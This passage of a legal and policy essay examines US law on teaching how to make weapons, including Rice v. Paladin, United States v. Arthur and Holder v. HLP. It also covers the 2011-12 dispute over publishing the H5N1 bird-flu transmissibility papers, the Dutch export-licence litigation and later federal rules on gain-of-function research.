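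Assistance gets much less protection. A burglar's lookout commits a crime by speaking, and so does someone who tells a bank robber the combination of the safe. In the department's example, an architecture professor is free to show students the blueprint of a bank. But if he gives it to robbers to help them, and they rob the bank, he is their accomplice even if he copied it from a textbook. The public availability of information is therefore almost no defence for an accomplice, although it is a strong one for a publisher.

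Existing criminal law did not cover everyone Feinstein and Biden had in mind. Conspiracy requires an agreement, and solicitation requires an attempt to persuade. Aiding and abetting requires that the helper share the criminal purpose and that someone actually commit the crime. An older federal statute on teaching people to use explosives applied only to riots and similar disorders. A man who sold a bomb-making lesson to a customer who had announced a bombing might escape all of these laws if he did not care whether the customer carried it out.

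The department agreed that Congress should close the gap, but it wanted to redraft Feinstein's knowledge requirement. Her text could have been read to cover a publisher who knew only that some unknown reader would probably misuse a book. It was also hard to use against its intended targets, because courts usually say that a person "knows" a future result only if he is practically certain of it. Someone who sells a manual to a boastful customer can hardly be certain that he will go through with a bombing. The department proposed to ask instead what the recipient intended when he received the instruction. A prosecutor would then have to show only that the speaker was aware of a "high probability" that the recipient had a criminal plan.

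The redraft also required that the recipient be a "particular person", so a bookseller would have to turn away one dangerous customer but could keep selling to everyone else. The department considered a looser standard, "reasonable cause to believe", but thought courts would be more likely to strike it down, since publishers who knew of suspicious people in their audience might stop publishing. The department also widened the proposal from explosives to all weapons of mass destruction, which is why the law, though prompted by a truck bomb, also applies to instruction about pathogens.

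### The *Hit Man* case

*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, the lawsuit over the murder manual, was on appeal when the department reported. The casebook *American Constitutionalism* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013) summarises the facts. In 1993 James Perry murdered three people for money, one of them a quadriplegic child. The child's father, who was also the former husband of another victim, had hired him. Perry had prepared with a 130-page book called *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, and the victims' relatives sued its publisher, Paladin Enterprises, for aiding and abetting the murders.

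Paladin wanted a ruling that the First Amendment protected the book whatever its purpose. To get that ruling without a trial, the company stipulated, or formally agreed for the sake of its motion, that it had intended criminals to use *Hit Man* to plan and carry out murders for hire. The stipulation also listed other readers, such as crime novelists, police officers and criminologists, and included a statement that Paladin had no specific knowledge of Perry's plans. The court had to assume these facts were true when it decided the motion.

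The trial judge ruled for Paladin in 1996. The Justice Department thought he was wrong to hold that a publisher's intent didn't matter, and in November 1997 the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed him. Judge Michael Luttig reasoned that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy of lawbreaking, a form of criticism of government, whereas *Hit Man* taught techniques of murder. Courts had long punished people for giving instructions that helped others evade taxes or make drugs. In Luttig's view, the book was so detailed that the instructor might as well have stood beside the killer, and a jury could find that it had virtually no value except as training for murder. He added that if the First Amendment protected Paladin, people could publish plans for poisoning a city's water supply, admit that they meant to help poisoners, and still not be held liable.

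Gillman and colleagues note that many media organisations and civil-liberties groups had urged the court to protect the publisher, Paladin. According to Luttig's opinion, these groups and Paladin argued that if a murder manual could make its publisher liable, broadcasters and publishers would face a lawsuit whenever someone copied a crime from a film, a book or a news report. This argument for protecting *Hit Man* did not depend on the book having any merit.

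Luttig replied that a film-maker does not intend anyone to copy the crime on screen, and that in nearly every copycat case a jury would have no basis to find such intent. That is a good reason why film-makers should win at trial, but it gives them less assurance of avoiding one, because a plaintiff can allege intent against any publisher, and other publishers would not make Paladin's concession. The concession also makes *Rice* a narrower precedent than the facts suggest. Luttig accepted that the First Amendment might sometimes bar liability for "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that someone could misuse information, but he did not have to decide when.

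Paladin settled in 1999 and agreed to stop selling the book, so no jury decided what the company had intended. Volokh later told an audience at Harvard that an internet search turned up about eight copies.

### Intent and knowledge in the 1999 statute

Congress finally passed Feinstein's proposal in 1999, with little comment, as part of a private relief bill for the Kerr-McGee Corporation. The law kept most of the Justice Department's redraft but was limited to federal crimes of violence. Its offences, in section 842(p) of title 18 of the United States Code, apply to companies as well as individuals, and neither requires that anyone go on to build or use a weapon.

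| | Section 842(p)(2)(A), the intent offence | Section 842(p)(2)(B), the knowledge offence |
|---|---|---|
| What the speaker must have in mind | A purpose that the information serve a federal crime of violence | Knowledge that the recipient intends to use it for one |
| Who receives the information | Anyone, including the general public | A specified person or persons, as the Fourth Circuit reads it |
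| Does indifference to the crime excuse the speaker? | Yes | No |

Prosecutors have seldom used either offence, and the two best-known early cases concerned intent. Sherman Austin, who ran an anarchist website in California, pleaded guilty over bomb-making information on the site and received a one-year prison sentence in 2003. Rodney Coronado, an environmental activist with an earlier conviction for arson, gave a talk in San Diego in 2003 and explained how he had made a fire bomb when someone in the audience asked. A jury could not agree on a verdict in 2007, and he later pleaded guilty in return for a sentence of a year and a day. Because both men pleaded guilty, neither case led to an appeals ruling on whether the statute is constitutional.

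The jury's disagreement is understandable, because Coronado was answering a question about his own past in front of a general audience. Jurors had to decide whether he wanted his listeners to burn buildings or was describing something he had done. The knowledge offence doesn't require proof of what the speaker wanted, but it makes his guilt depend on what someone else was planning.

### *United States v. Arthur*

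On 3 December 2025, in *United States of America v. Christopher Clark Arthur*, the Fourth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on whether the knowledge offence violates the First Amendment. Judge Steven Agee (2025) wrote for the two-to-one majority.

Christopher Arthur ran a North Carolina company, Tackleberry Solutions, that sold videos and manuals on fighting off a tyrannical government. One manual warned that some of its methods might be "highly illegal" and disclaimed any wish to hurt the innocent. In June 2020 one of his customers, Joshua Blessed, was involved in a fatal incident. FBI agents found six of Arthur's manuals at Blessed's home in Richmond, Virginia, along with 14 live pipe bombs identical to those in the manuals.

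Prosecutors based the teaching charge on a private lesson, not on the manuals. An FBI informant known as "Buckshot" wrote to Arthur after watching one of his videos, and Arthur invited him to a paid training session. Buckshot said that agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had been to his house and would probably come back, and that he wanted to be ready. Arthur spent the next three hours teaching him how to fortify the house, partly with explosives. He offered to help design and build one arrangement, which he called "a freaking death box".

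FBI agents arrested Arthur in January 2022. After a three-day trial and two hours of deliberation, a jury convicted him on all nine counts. Eight of them concerned illegal weapons and explosive devices found at his home. The judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison, including the maximum of 20 years for the lesson.

On appeal Arthur argued that the knowledge offence was overbroad because it also threatened people whose speech the First Amendment protects. He did not claim that what he had told Buckshot was protected. Agee rejected the overbreadth argument mainly because he classed the forbidden teaching as speech integral to criminal conduct. That category comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), in which the Supreme Court let a state stop pickets who were pressing a company to make an agreement that broke state trade law. Courts have since applied it to conspiracy, solicitation,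 extortion, perjury and aiding and abetting.

Agee compared the lesson to a sale, reasoning that if Buckshot had announced his plan and Arthur had handed him finished explosives, nobody would doubt that Arthur had contributed to the crime. He saw no practical difference between supplying the explosives and teaching Buckshot to make them. He acknowledged that an ordinary accomplice must want the crime to succeed, whereas the statute requires only knowledge of the other person's plan. But he called this "a distinction without a difference" for First Amendment purposes, because someone who deliberately teaches a would-be killer is helping him whether or not he wants the crime to succeed. He wrote that no Supreme Court decision had limited the category to speakers who themselves intend a crime.

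Agee wrote that without the forbidden lesson the recipient "would lack the means" to commit the crime, and that the lesson was therefore necessary to it. This will often be false, because the Justice Department had found in 1997 that anyone could get such instructions from a library. But the comparison with accomplices holds without that claim. A lookout is guilty even if the burglars would have got away without him, and the architecture professor is guilty even if the robbers could have found the blueprint themselves. Agee's result is easier to defend by this comparison than by arguing that bomb-making lessons are indispensable. A prosecutor would need evidence of uplift to show that a lesson was indispensable, but not to show deliberate help.

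The facts also raise a question about Arthur's knowledge. Agee wrote that Buckshot had told Arthur he wanted to kill ATF agents, but the words Agee quoted are vaguer. Buckshot said that the agents would be back and "I want to be ready". Arthur's replies leave little doubt about what the two men were discussing, but the jury still had to infer his knowledge from the whole conversation. Buckshot was also an FBI informant who presumably had no plan to kill anyone, and it is odd to say that someone "knows" of a plan that does not exist. The judges did not need to resolve this because Arthur challenged the statute as a whole, not its use against him.

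### When the speaker must know

At oral argument, Arthur's lawyer described a speaker who gives bomb-making information to a large audience and learns only later that one listener plans an attack. The lawyer said this speaker would have to choose between withdrawing the information and risking prosecution.

Agee answered that the speaker must have the knowledge when the teaching or distribution happens. In his example, someone sends a book on bomb-making to ten people, and one of them writes back that he will use it for a violent crime. The sender has not committed the offence, because the teaching was over before he knew. For the same reason, Agee doubted that leaving information online after such a message would be a crime. He did not discuss a sender who replies with further advice, but the rule would not protect that sender, who would be teaching again after learning of the plan.

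Agee also thought the statute's wording pointed to lessons aimed at specified people. Congress had dropped the word "particular" from the phrase "particular person" in the Justice Department's draft, but Agee drew much the same limit from "such person", which refers back to the recipient. He put this in a footnote and said the court need not decide the point, so a later panel could read the text differently. That would leave a publisher who had received one threatening letter in a much weaker position.

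### Judge Gregory's dissent

Judge Roger Gregory would have struck down the knowledge offence. He agreed that Congress could punish some of the speech it covers, including speech like Arthur's, but thought the rest was too much to sacrifice.

Gregory began with the breadth of the statute, which covers information "pertaining to, in whole or in part", the making or use of an explosive. Courts have counted gasoline and even methane released into the air as explosives, so a physics lecture on energy could qualify. Only the mental-state requirement separates such a lecture from a crime, and Gregory considered it too weak, because courts let juries infer knowledge when a defendant deliberately avoided finding out. His example was a pharmacist who had bought medicines at suspiciously low prices. Similarly, a prosecutor might argue that a professor knew a listener planned to misuse a lecture if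 the professor had received a letter from someone saying so, or had noticed a listener in a T-shirt that suggested a liking for violence.

Gregory's main objection was that the statute forbids speech because of "the intent of the listener". People always know their own purposes, so they can be reasonably sure whether a law against a bad purpose applies to them, but they can only guess at a listener's purposes. A cautious speaker who is unsure about an audience will therefore say less than the law allows, even if no jury would have convicted him. Agee had pointed out that the case was apparently one of the first prosecutions under the knowledge offence in 26 years, which suggested that knowledge is hard to prove. Gregory thought this missed the point, because people silence themselves for fear of a trial even when trials are rare.

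He also denied that the teaching was integral to a crime. In his view, that category covers speech that is itself the means of committing the offence, such as a threat in extortion, and in every recognised example the speaker intends the crime. Teaching publicly available facts to someone with bad plans is not itself a crime, even if it may make one easier to commit.

Gregory is persuasive about the statute's wording but less so about how much speech it deters. The T-shirt example is weak, since nobody learns of a planned bombing from a T-shirt. The letter is a better example, and Agee did not fully answer it. He had dismissed Arthur's worried physics teachers as far-fetched and said that nothing in those examples involved knowledge, but Gregory's professor has received a warning. The 1997 report gives a better reply, which is that a speaker in this position has to refuse one person and may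 go on teaching everyone else. That burden is real but small compared with withdrawing a book or cancelling a course.

*Arthur* binds federal courts only in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas. Five weeks later another Fourth Circuit judge, Wynn (2026), opened an opinion by listing speech that "intentionally solicits or facilitates a specific crime" among the kinds the government may punish. The defendant in that case, Ali Al-Timimi, had made inflammatory statements after the 11 September 2001 attacks, but Wynn wrote that he had urged no concrete plan and given no operational assistance. Arthur, by contrast, gave a great deal of operational assistance. The word "intentionally" could still help a future defendant who knew of a plan but did not share its aim, if a court takes the word to require a wish for the crime to succeed and not just deliberate teaching.

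### Expert advice to terrorist groups

The Supreme Court has not ruled on section 842(p), but in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) it upheld a law that punishes some speech because of who receives it. The law forbids giving "material support", including training and expert advice, to foreign groups that the State Department has designated as terrorist organisations. The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a designated group, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully.

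The Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress could forbid even this peaceful help. The speaker had to know only that the group was designated a terrorist organization or engaged in terrorism, and did not have to want any attack to succeed. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that peaceful help could free up a group's resources for violence and make the group look more legitimate, and he gave weight to the judgment of Congress and the executive on national security. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, would have required the government to show that the speaker knew or intended that the help would further terrorism.

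Neither opinion in *Arthur* discusses *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, although it helps both sides. For the government, it shows that a speaker's knowledge about a recipient can be enough to justify punishment, even where the lesson itself is harmless. Teaching explosives to a self-declared killer looks far easier to punish than teaching international law to a militant group. A defendant can point to the decision's limits. It concerned speech to foreign groups, or in coordination with them, and it left people free to say whatever they liked about those groups independently. Roberts added that the Court was not suggesting that Congress could apply the same ban to domestic organisations. Speakers can also check the State Department's published list of designated groups, but there is no such list of people planning to build a bomb.

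### Volokh's narrower use of intent

Volokh would draw the line in almost the opposite place from Gregory. Volokh's exception for speech to a few people the speaker knows are likely criminals is close to the knowledge offence as Agee read it, and none of his three exceptions depends on the speaker's purpose alone. Under his scheme, the First Amendment would normally protect someone who posted bomb instructions publicly in the hope of an attack. It would also protect *Hit Man*, unless a court found that the book had almost no lawful use.

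This apparent leniency exists because purpose is hard to prove fairly. A jury that has to guess why someone published a manual may guess from the publisher's politics, and an anarchist will look guiltier than a chemist who printed the same page. The 1997 report confirms this danger, since it says that a prosecutor could not punish a manual for advocating violence but could use the advocacy as evidence of what the author wanted. Gregory trusted purpose because speakers know their own intentions, but jurors do not know what those intentions are. *Fourth Circuit (2-1) Upholds Ban on Teaching Any Person How to Make* (2025), Volokh's post on *Arthur* at The Volokh Conspiracy, summarises both opinions without arguing for either.

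### Three speakers

Suppose a chemistry lecturer explains to 200 students why some compounds are unstable. She can foresee that, over a long career, one of her students might misuse what she teaches, but that does not make her guilty of either offence. On the statute's wording alone, she could be guilty only if she learns before the lecture that a particular student is planning an attack and means to use the lesson for it, and then lectures with him in the room. Even then, a prosecutor would have the further difficulty that she was addressing the whole class, because Agee's footnote suggests that the teaching must be directed at a specified person. She would be wise to keep the student out and call the police, but she would not have to drop the subject.

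Suppose someone anonymously posts bomb-making instructions on a website. The writer does not know who reads them, so the knowledge offence does not apply. If a reader later emails to announce an attack, that does not make the earlier posting a crime under *Arthur*, though a helpful reply might be one. The intent offence could still apply, depending on what else is on the site. If the page is a dry technical account, a prosecutor will struggle to prove a criminal purpose. If it also urges readers to attack government buildings, that can be evidence of the purpose. Instructions that are equally useful to a bomber may therefore be lawful on one site and criminal on another.

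A private tutor whose pupil describes a plot is the speaker most exposed to the knowledge offence. If he then teaches the pupil how to build the weapon, he commits the offence even if he disapproves of the plot, wants only his fee and suspects that the pupil will not carry it out. He is still guilty if the same instructions are in every library, or if the police arrest the pupil the next morning. The offence does not cover lessons he gave before he heard of the plot, but it may cover every answer he gives afterwards.

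If the pupil says instead that he is writing a novel, the tutor is probably safe if he believes it. He is less safe if he suspects a lie and avoids asking, because a jury may treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Gregory would apply only the ordinary law of accomplices and the intent offence, so a tutor who only wanted the money would go free. That tutor could go to prison under Agee's reading and Volokh's proposal.

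## Asking scientists to withhold results: the H5N1 bird-flu papers

A scientist who publishes an experiment to help prevent a pandemic commits neither offence in the 1999 statute, even if a terrorist could use the article. In late 2011 the US government reviewed two such articles, both on the H5N1 bird-flu virus, and asked the authors and journals to leave out the details. They provisionally agreed, but the government's advisers later changed their minds, and both articles appeared in full in 2012. Only the Dutch government used legal compulsion, requiring one of the scientists to get an export licence before sending his manuscript abroad.

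### What the two teams showed

H5N1 spread around the world among birds from 2003 and sometimes infected people who worked closely with them. Tu's *Between Publishing and Perishing* reported in 2012 that the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 602 human cases, about 60% of them fatal. The true death rate was probably lower, because the count included only laboratory-confirmed infections. The virus did not pass easily between people, which may be why it had not caused a pandemic.

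Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin at Madison wanted to know whether H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread easily between people. Working separately, with money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), their teams each produced an altered H5N1 virus that spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. The results suggested that H5N1 might be able to cause a human pandemic, though virologists disagreed about how easily the altered virus would infect or kill people.

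The manuscripts went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that the Department of Health and Human Services had set up in 2005. It advises the government on dual-use research, which is legitimate research whose results could also be used to cause serious harm. In its first year, the board had unanimously supported publishing work that reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people. The board was more worried about H5N1. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, it asked whether "malevolent individuals, organizations, or governments" could use the findings to build a virus deadlier than the one of 1918.

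### From redaction to full publication

On 20 December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity announced its recommendation that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but remove the data that would let a reader repeat the experiments. *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012), the board's own account of the dispute, calls this recommendation unprecedented. The government passed it on to the journals, whose editors agreed to consider the cuts only if officials found a way to give the full results to the researchers and health agencies that needed them.

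Fouchier and Kawaoka also accepted the advice at first. On 20 January 2012 they and several dozen colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium, later extended, on experiments of this kind. The moratorium did not settle what should happen to the two papers.

In February, a group of prominent virologists and one bioethicist convened by the WHO recommended publishing everything. The Department of Health and Human Services then asked the board to look again, and it met on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. Since December, one author had clarified that ferrets did not die when they caught the altered virus through the air, and new evidence had suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature. The board also heard a classified briefing on the security risks and learned that officials still had no way to share the details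 only with people who would use them for public health.

The board voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It split 12 to 6 on Fouchier's paper, with the majority in favour of publication after further scientific review and revision. The six dissenters thought the revised text would still enable misuse in the near term. One member complained that NIH had chosen speakers and briefings that favoured publication. NIH managed the board and had paid for the experiments, so it had an interest in the outcome, but the alleged bias does not explain why the members judged the two papers differently. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

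### The argument over the missing details

In December the board advised publishing the result without the method. Governments could respond to the news that H5N1 might become transmissible without knowing how to cause this, but someone who wanted to start a pandemic would need the method. Michael Osterholm, a board member, did not want to give malicious readers "a road map on how to make bad bugs really bad". The philosopher David Resnik thought a redacted article was a fair compromise between promoting research and preventing harm.

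Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, collects these arguments and the replies to them. Fouchier said the mutations would tell health workers what to look for in the field, so they could try to eradicate a dangerous strain early. If that failed, laboratories would at least have gained months to test vaccines and drugs. Paul Keim, who chaired the board, doubted both benefits: he was "not confident at all" that anyone would notice an emerging virus in time, and he thought the existing vaccines and drugs were too weak to stop it. If Keim was right, full publication offered little benefit to weigh against even a small risk of misuse.

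Publication could also lead to an accident, because laboratories with poorer safety standards might repeat the work. Enemark cites an estimate by Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani that the chance of such research accidentally infecting a scientist somewhere approaches 20% over ten years. Redaction would reduce this risk by limiting how many laboratories could repeat the experiment.

Fouchier and two colleagues replied that people with bad intentions did not need the manuscript, because methods for making similar viruses had already been published. Enemark answers, as Judge Warren had, that assembling scattered information reduces the time and skill a reader needs. But written instructions have limits. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, found that their success depends heavily on organisation and management, which do not transfer easily between places. Her finding is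 a good reason to worry less about an amateur who reads the methods in *Science*, but it is less reassuring about a well-run state laboratory.

Fouchier's two main arguments are also hard to reconcile, because a paper that added almost nothing to what was already in print could hardly be vital to public health. He could reply that the methods were old but the findings were new. However, those findings included the specific mutations, which were among the details the board wanted to withhold.

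The editors defended full publication on public-health grounds. Philip Campbell of *Nature* said influenza researchers needed the full details. Bruce Alberts of *Science* said many of them had a "bona fide need" for the information, especially those working with related strains. Secrecy could also damage international cooperation, because poorer countries supply many of the virus samples that researchers study and, under a 2011 agreement, expect to share in the benefits. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, warned the board that withholding the methods might endanger that agreement.

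Richard Ebright, a Rutgers scientist who wanted all such research to stop, called controls on publication "utterly futile". Fouchier had announced his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and scientists outside the two laboratories already knew the methods. Someone could therefore reject redaction and still think the work too dangerous to do. Ebright's view also suggests that the government acted too late, since it had paid for the experiments before it began to worry about the papers.

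In its November 2012 report the board listed four features of H5N1 research that might justify cutting, delaying or restricting a publication:

- The research produces a virus that could cause substantial harm.
- The harm could happen soon.
- Vaccines, drugs and other defences are missing or inadequate.
- A person could misuse the results with little additional information and with skills and materials that are easy to get.

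The last feature is close to the question of weapons uplift, because it concerns what a reader could do with the results. Including it makes the list more demanding than Warren's "disparity of risk". But the board added that a single feature might be decisive, and that ease of misuse would matter less if the potential harm were great enough. That exception raises Warren's problem again. The board admitted that these assessments rest on "informed but subjective judgments".

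### Giving the details only to approved readers

Redaction would have been easier to accept if officials had found a way to send the missing pages to the right people. John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, told a critical congressman that the government had never before needed a system for restricting such results. Alberts said that his journal published in full by default because no such mechanism existed.

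Under a 1985 Reagan administration directive, the federal government was to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and classify them if security required it. Tu points out that the board's first recommendation fit neither option. The information would have been restricted but unclassified, without the openness of ordinary science or the established rules for protecting secrets.

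Fouchier estimated that he could have shared the findings with more than 100 organisations and probably 1,000 experts. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 1,000 readers had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking the details in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year would be about 63% (1 − 0.999^1,000). If each reader's chance were 1 in 10,000, the risk would be about 10% in the first year and 63% over ten years. Osterholm and the smallpox expert Donald Henderson proposed sharing the data only with a small group of researchers in the WHO network. A shorter list would be safer, but it might exclude people who could have used the data.

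Someone would also have had to decide who counted as a legitimate reader. Tu notes that the FBI identified Bruce Ivins, a government anthrax researcher, as the perpetrator of the 2001 anthrax attacks. Someone with his credentials would have had a strong claim to restricted data, and so might a foreign national laboratory hiding a weapons programme. Sharing the data with honest foreign partners would have been difficult too. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis* points out that unpublished research results can become subject to export controls in the United States, so a scientist might need a licence even to discuss them with a colleague abroad.

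Enemark proposes that a government issue a permit for "targeted export". A journal would first check the quality of the research, and the scientist would then send it to a list of approved recipients instead of publishing it. Enemark concedes that recipients could forward the data, but expects fewer people to see it than if a major journal printed it. The government would also send the findings to every member state of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. That would answer suspicions of secret weapons work, but it creates a larger problem, because any member government running a secret programme would receive the method.

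### When a request becomes coercion

Kraemer and Gostin, in *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science*, concluded that the board's request did not violate the First Amendment. They thought that censoring the journals by law would usually be an unconstitutional prior restraint unless the government had a compelling interest. They saw the clearest case for restricting publication in research that the government has properly classified. They were less sure about sensitive but unclassified information, where they would ask whether the security risk is genuine and whether the restraint is the least restrictive alternative.

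The request was lawful because the scientists and editors could refuse it. The Supreme Court has examined whether people who receive such requests are really free to refuse. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban books, but the Court held that it was running a system of informal censorship. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously reaffirmed that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. Among other evidence, courts can consider the official's power over the recipient, the wording of the message and any threat of consequences for refusing.

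By those standards the H5N1 request looks like persuasion. The board could only advise, and the accounts by Enemark and Tu report no threat to anyone who refused. The editors felt free enough to set their own condition. The scientists were more exposed because NIH had funded their work and would judge their future applications. Tu thought that NIH's financial power might leave researchers and journals with "very little leverage" to reject the board's advice. A laboratory may feel that pressure, but its dependence on an agency is not enough to make the agency's request coercive. If an NIH official had told Kawaoka that his next grant depended on the cuts, the legal position would have been very different.

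Editors had also faced political pressure before. After *Science* published a 2002 paper on the laboratory synthesis of poliovirus, a congressman introduced a resolution accusing the journal of publishing a blueprint for terrorists. Congress is free to criticise a journal, but editors who expect that criticism to lead to legislation may give in before anyone threatens them, and the First Amendment offers little remedy when they do.

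The ACLU had backed *The Progressive* in 1979, but the main accounts of the H5N1 dispute, the board's report and Enemark's history, mention no part played by it or any similar group. They describe scientists, editors, security experts and health officials. Civil-liberties groups may still have commented, and their absence from these accounts does not mean that they approved of redaction. They may be absent because there was no American court order or prosecution for them to challenge. Scientists themselves defended open publication. The European Society for Virology (2015), for example, called for a discussion of Fouchier's case that would cover freedom of research and free dissemination of results.

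### The Dutch export licence

Dutch officials were also worried, and many wanted to block Fouchier's paper altogether. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), they had no law for that purpose, so they turned to export controls. A 2009 European Union regulation requires a licence to send certain "dual-use" goods and technology outside the Union. Its list includes highly pathogenic H5 bird-flu viruses, and "technology" includes technical data sent by email. Before 2012, no European government had required a scientist to get a licence to submit a manuscript to a journal.

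In April 2012 the Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence. Deliberately exporting without one carried a maximum penalty of six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. He was not allowed to discuss the work with foreigners either. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012) reported that he said he would send the paper to *Science* anyway. He then applied for the licence under protest. Henk Bleker, the responsible minister, granted it on 27 April, saying that he had weighed the freedom of research and publication against health and safety and had taken account of the American board's new advice.

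American lawyers would call this a prior restraint, even though the approval came quickly. Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the requirement in court. Fouchier relied on two exceptions in the regulation, one for information already in the public domain and one for basic scientific research.

The District Court of Noord-Holland rejected both arguments on 20 September 2013. It read the exceptions narrowly because the regulation was meant to prevent the spread of weapons. Fouchier had gone beyond published methods by identifying the specific genetic changes involved, and the court took *Science*'s interest in the paper as further evidence that the findings were new. The court also held that making an airborne H5N1 virus was a practical goal, so the research was not basic. It added that letting individual researchers decide this for themselves would undermine states'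 duty to control biological weapons.

The ruling on basic research is open to doubt. The regulation defines basic research as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". Almost every experiment tries to make something specific happen, so a court that treats an experiment's immediate aim as a practical goal will count very little research as basic. But Fouchier had weakened his position by publicly defending the work as a way to improve surveillance and test vaccines. Enemark notes that the vague boundary lets scientists call the same project "applied" when they seek funding and "basic" when they want to avoid a licence.

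In mid-2015 the Court of Appeal in Amsterdam threw out the lower court's ruling on procedural grounds. Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, so he had suffered no damage and had no remaining legal interest in the case. The appeal judges therefore did not decide whether his work was basic research or whether the regulation covered his manuscript. The only judgment in the Dutch government's favour on the main question no longer stands, so its belief that the litigation vindicated its approach goes too far. As in the *Progressive* case, no higher court had decided whether the government was entitled to hold up publication.

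After the procedural ruling, if the next scientist applies for a licence and gets it, a court may rule that he has no grounds for complaint. He would have a stronger case if the government refused him a licence, or he could publish without one and risk prison.

### Conditions on public money

NIH could have tried to control publication by requiring the scientists it funded to submit papers for approval before sending them to a journal. Kraemer and Gostin thought the law on such grant conditions was unclear, but considered them "arguably unconstitutional" when the research is unclassified.

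The argument against such funding conditions is that the government should not be able to buy a power of censorship that it could not exercise directly. Few university scientists can turn down federal grants, so a condition on them can work much like a general law. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed the government to forbid abortion counselling within federally funded family-planning projects. But the Court added that universities are a traditional sphere of free expression, where the vagueness and overbreadth doctrines limit the conditions that the government can attach to its money. Later that year, a federal trial judge relied partly on this passage when he struck down a clause in an NIH contract with Stanford University. The clause would have let officials block publication of preliminary results from artificial-heart research.

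The reply is that nobody has to take the grant. On this view, the government may choose to buy research whose results stay confidential, as it does with classified contracts. The condition would cover only the publicly funded results, and the scientist could speak freely about everything else. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review before publication. That decision gives the argument limited support, because the officer had held a position of trust with access to government secrets, whereas Kawaoka was doing civilian research at a university.

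A narrow condition that covers a few dangerous kinds of experiment, and that the laboratory accepts before the work begins, would have a better chance in court than the clause in the Stanford contract. The government takes less legal risk if it declines to pay for the experiment. Choosing which experiments to fund restricts no one's speech, although nobody learns the results unless someone else pays for the work. Federal policy has moved mainly in this direction since 2012.

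### Federal policy since the dispute

The government issued its first oversight policy for dual-use research of concern on 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second review. Under the policy, officials would screen research proposals involving any of 15 high-risk pathogens. A 2014 policy covered oversight by research institutions, and 2017 guidance covered pathogens that might cause a pandemic. A 2024 policy combined oversight of dual-use research of concern and potential pandemic pathogens in one document.

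President Trump's executive order of May 2025 suspended federal funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more harmful, and called for a new policy. Reason (2025) reported in September that the order's deadlines had passed without one. On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced the 2024 policy and the earlier oversight rules. The new policy bans federal funding for research that is intended to cause, or risks causing, any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or infect new hosts, if the research could also have serious consequences for society.

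| Activity | What the July 2026 policy provides |
|---|---|
| Federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research | Forbidden |
| Federally funded research that might fall into that category | Allowed only after an independent body has reviewed it |
| Privately funded research of these kinds at an institution with federal life-science money | The institution must identify it and report it every year |
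| The same research at an institution without federal money | Voluntary oversight, though failure to provide it may affect future funding |
| Purely computational research, including software that designs new organisms | Not forbidden, unless a listed foreign person or institution takes part |
| Publication | Journals may consider stricter review, and funding terms may limit how scientists share information |

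The policy therefore governs funding directly and many experiments indirectly. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. The policy mostly leaves publication to authors and editors. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary on the health department's website, states that the policy is not intended to impede researchers' ability to publish.

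Two provisions could still affect what scientists publish. A laboratory whose research might become dangerous must agree to a plan for reducing the risk, which can include warning a journal before submission and "other information sharing management". Institutions must also "avoid public release of information compromising national security", but this requirement appears in a passage about their reporting and oversight duties, so it may not be meant to cover journal articles. If an agency used either provision to make a scientist cut material from a paper, it would again raise the constitutional question that Kraemer and Gostin left open.

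The details depend on guidance from each funding agency. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, kept the suspended projects on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. It gave agencies 120 days from the policy's release to publish their guidance, which ended in mid-November. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the American Society for Microbiology objected to the policy's broad definitions, saying they would hamper the response to future outbreaks. That objection is about lost research, so it would apply even if every scientist remained free to publish.

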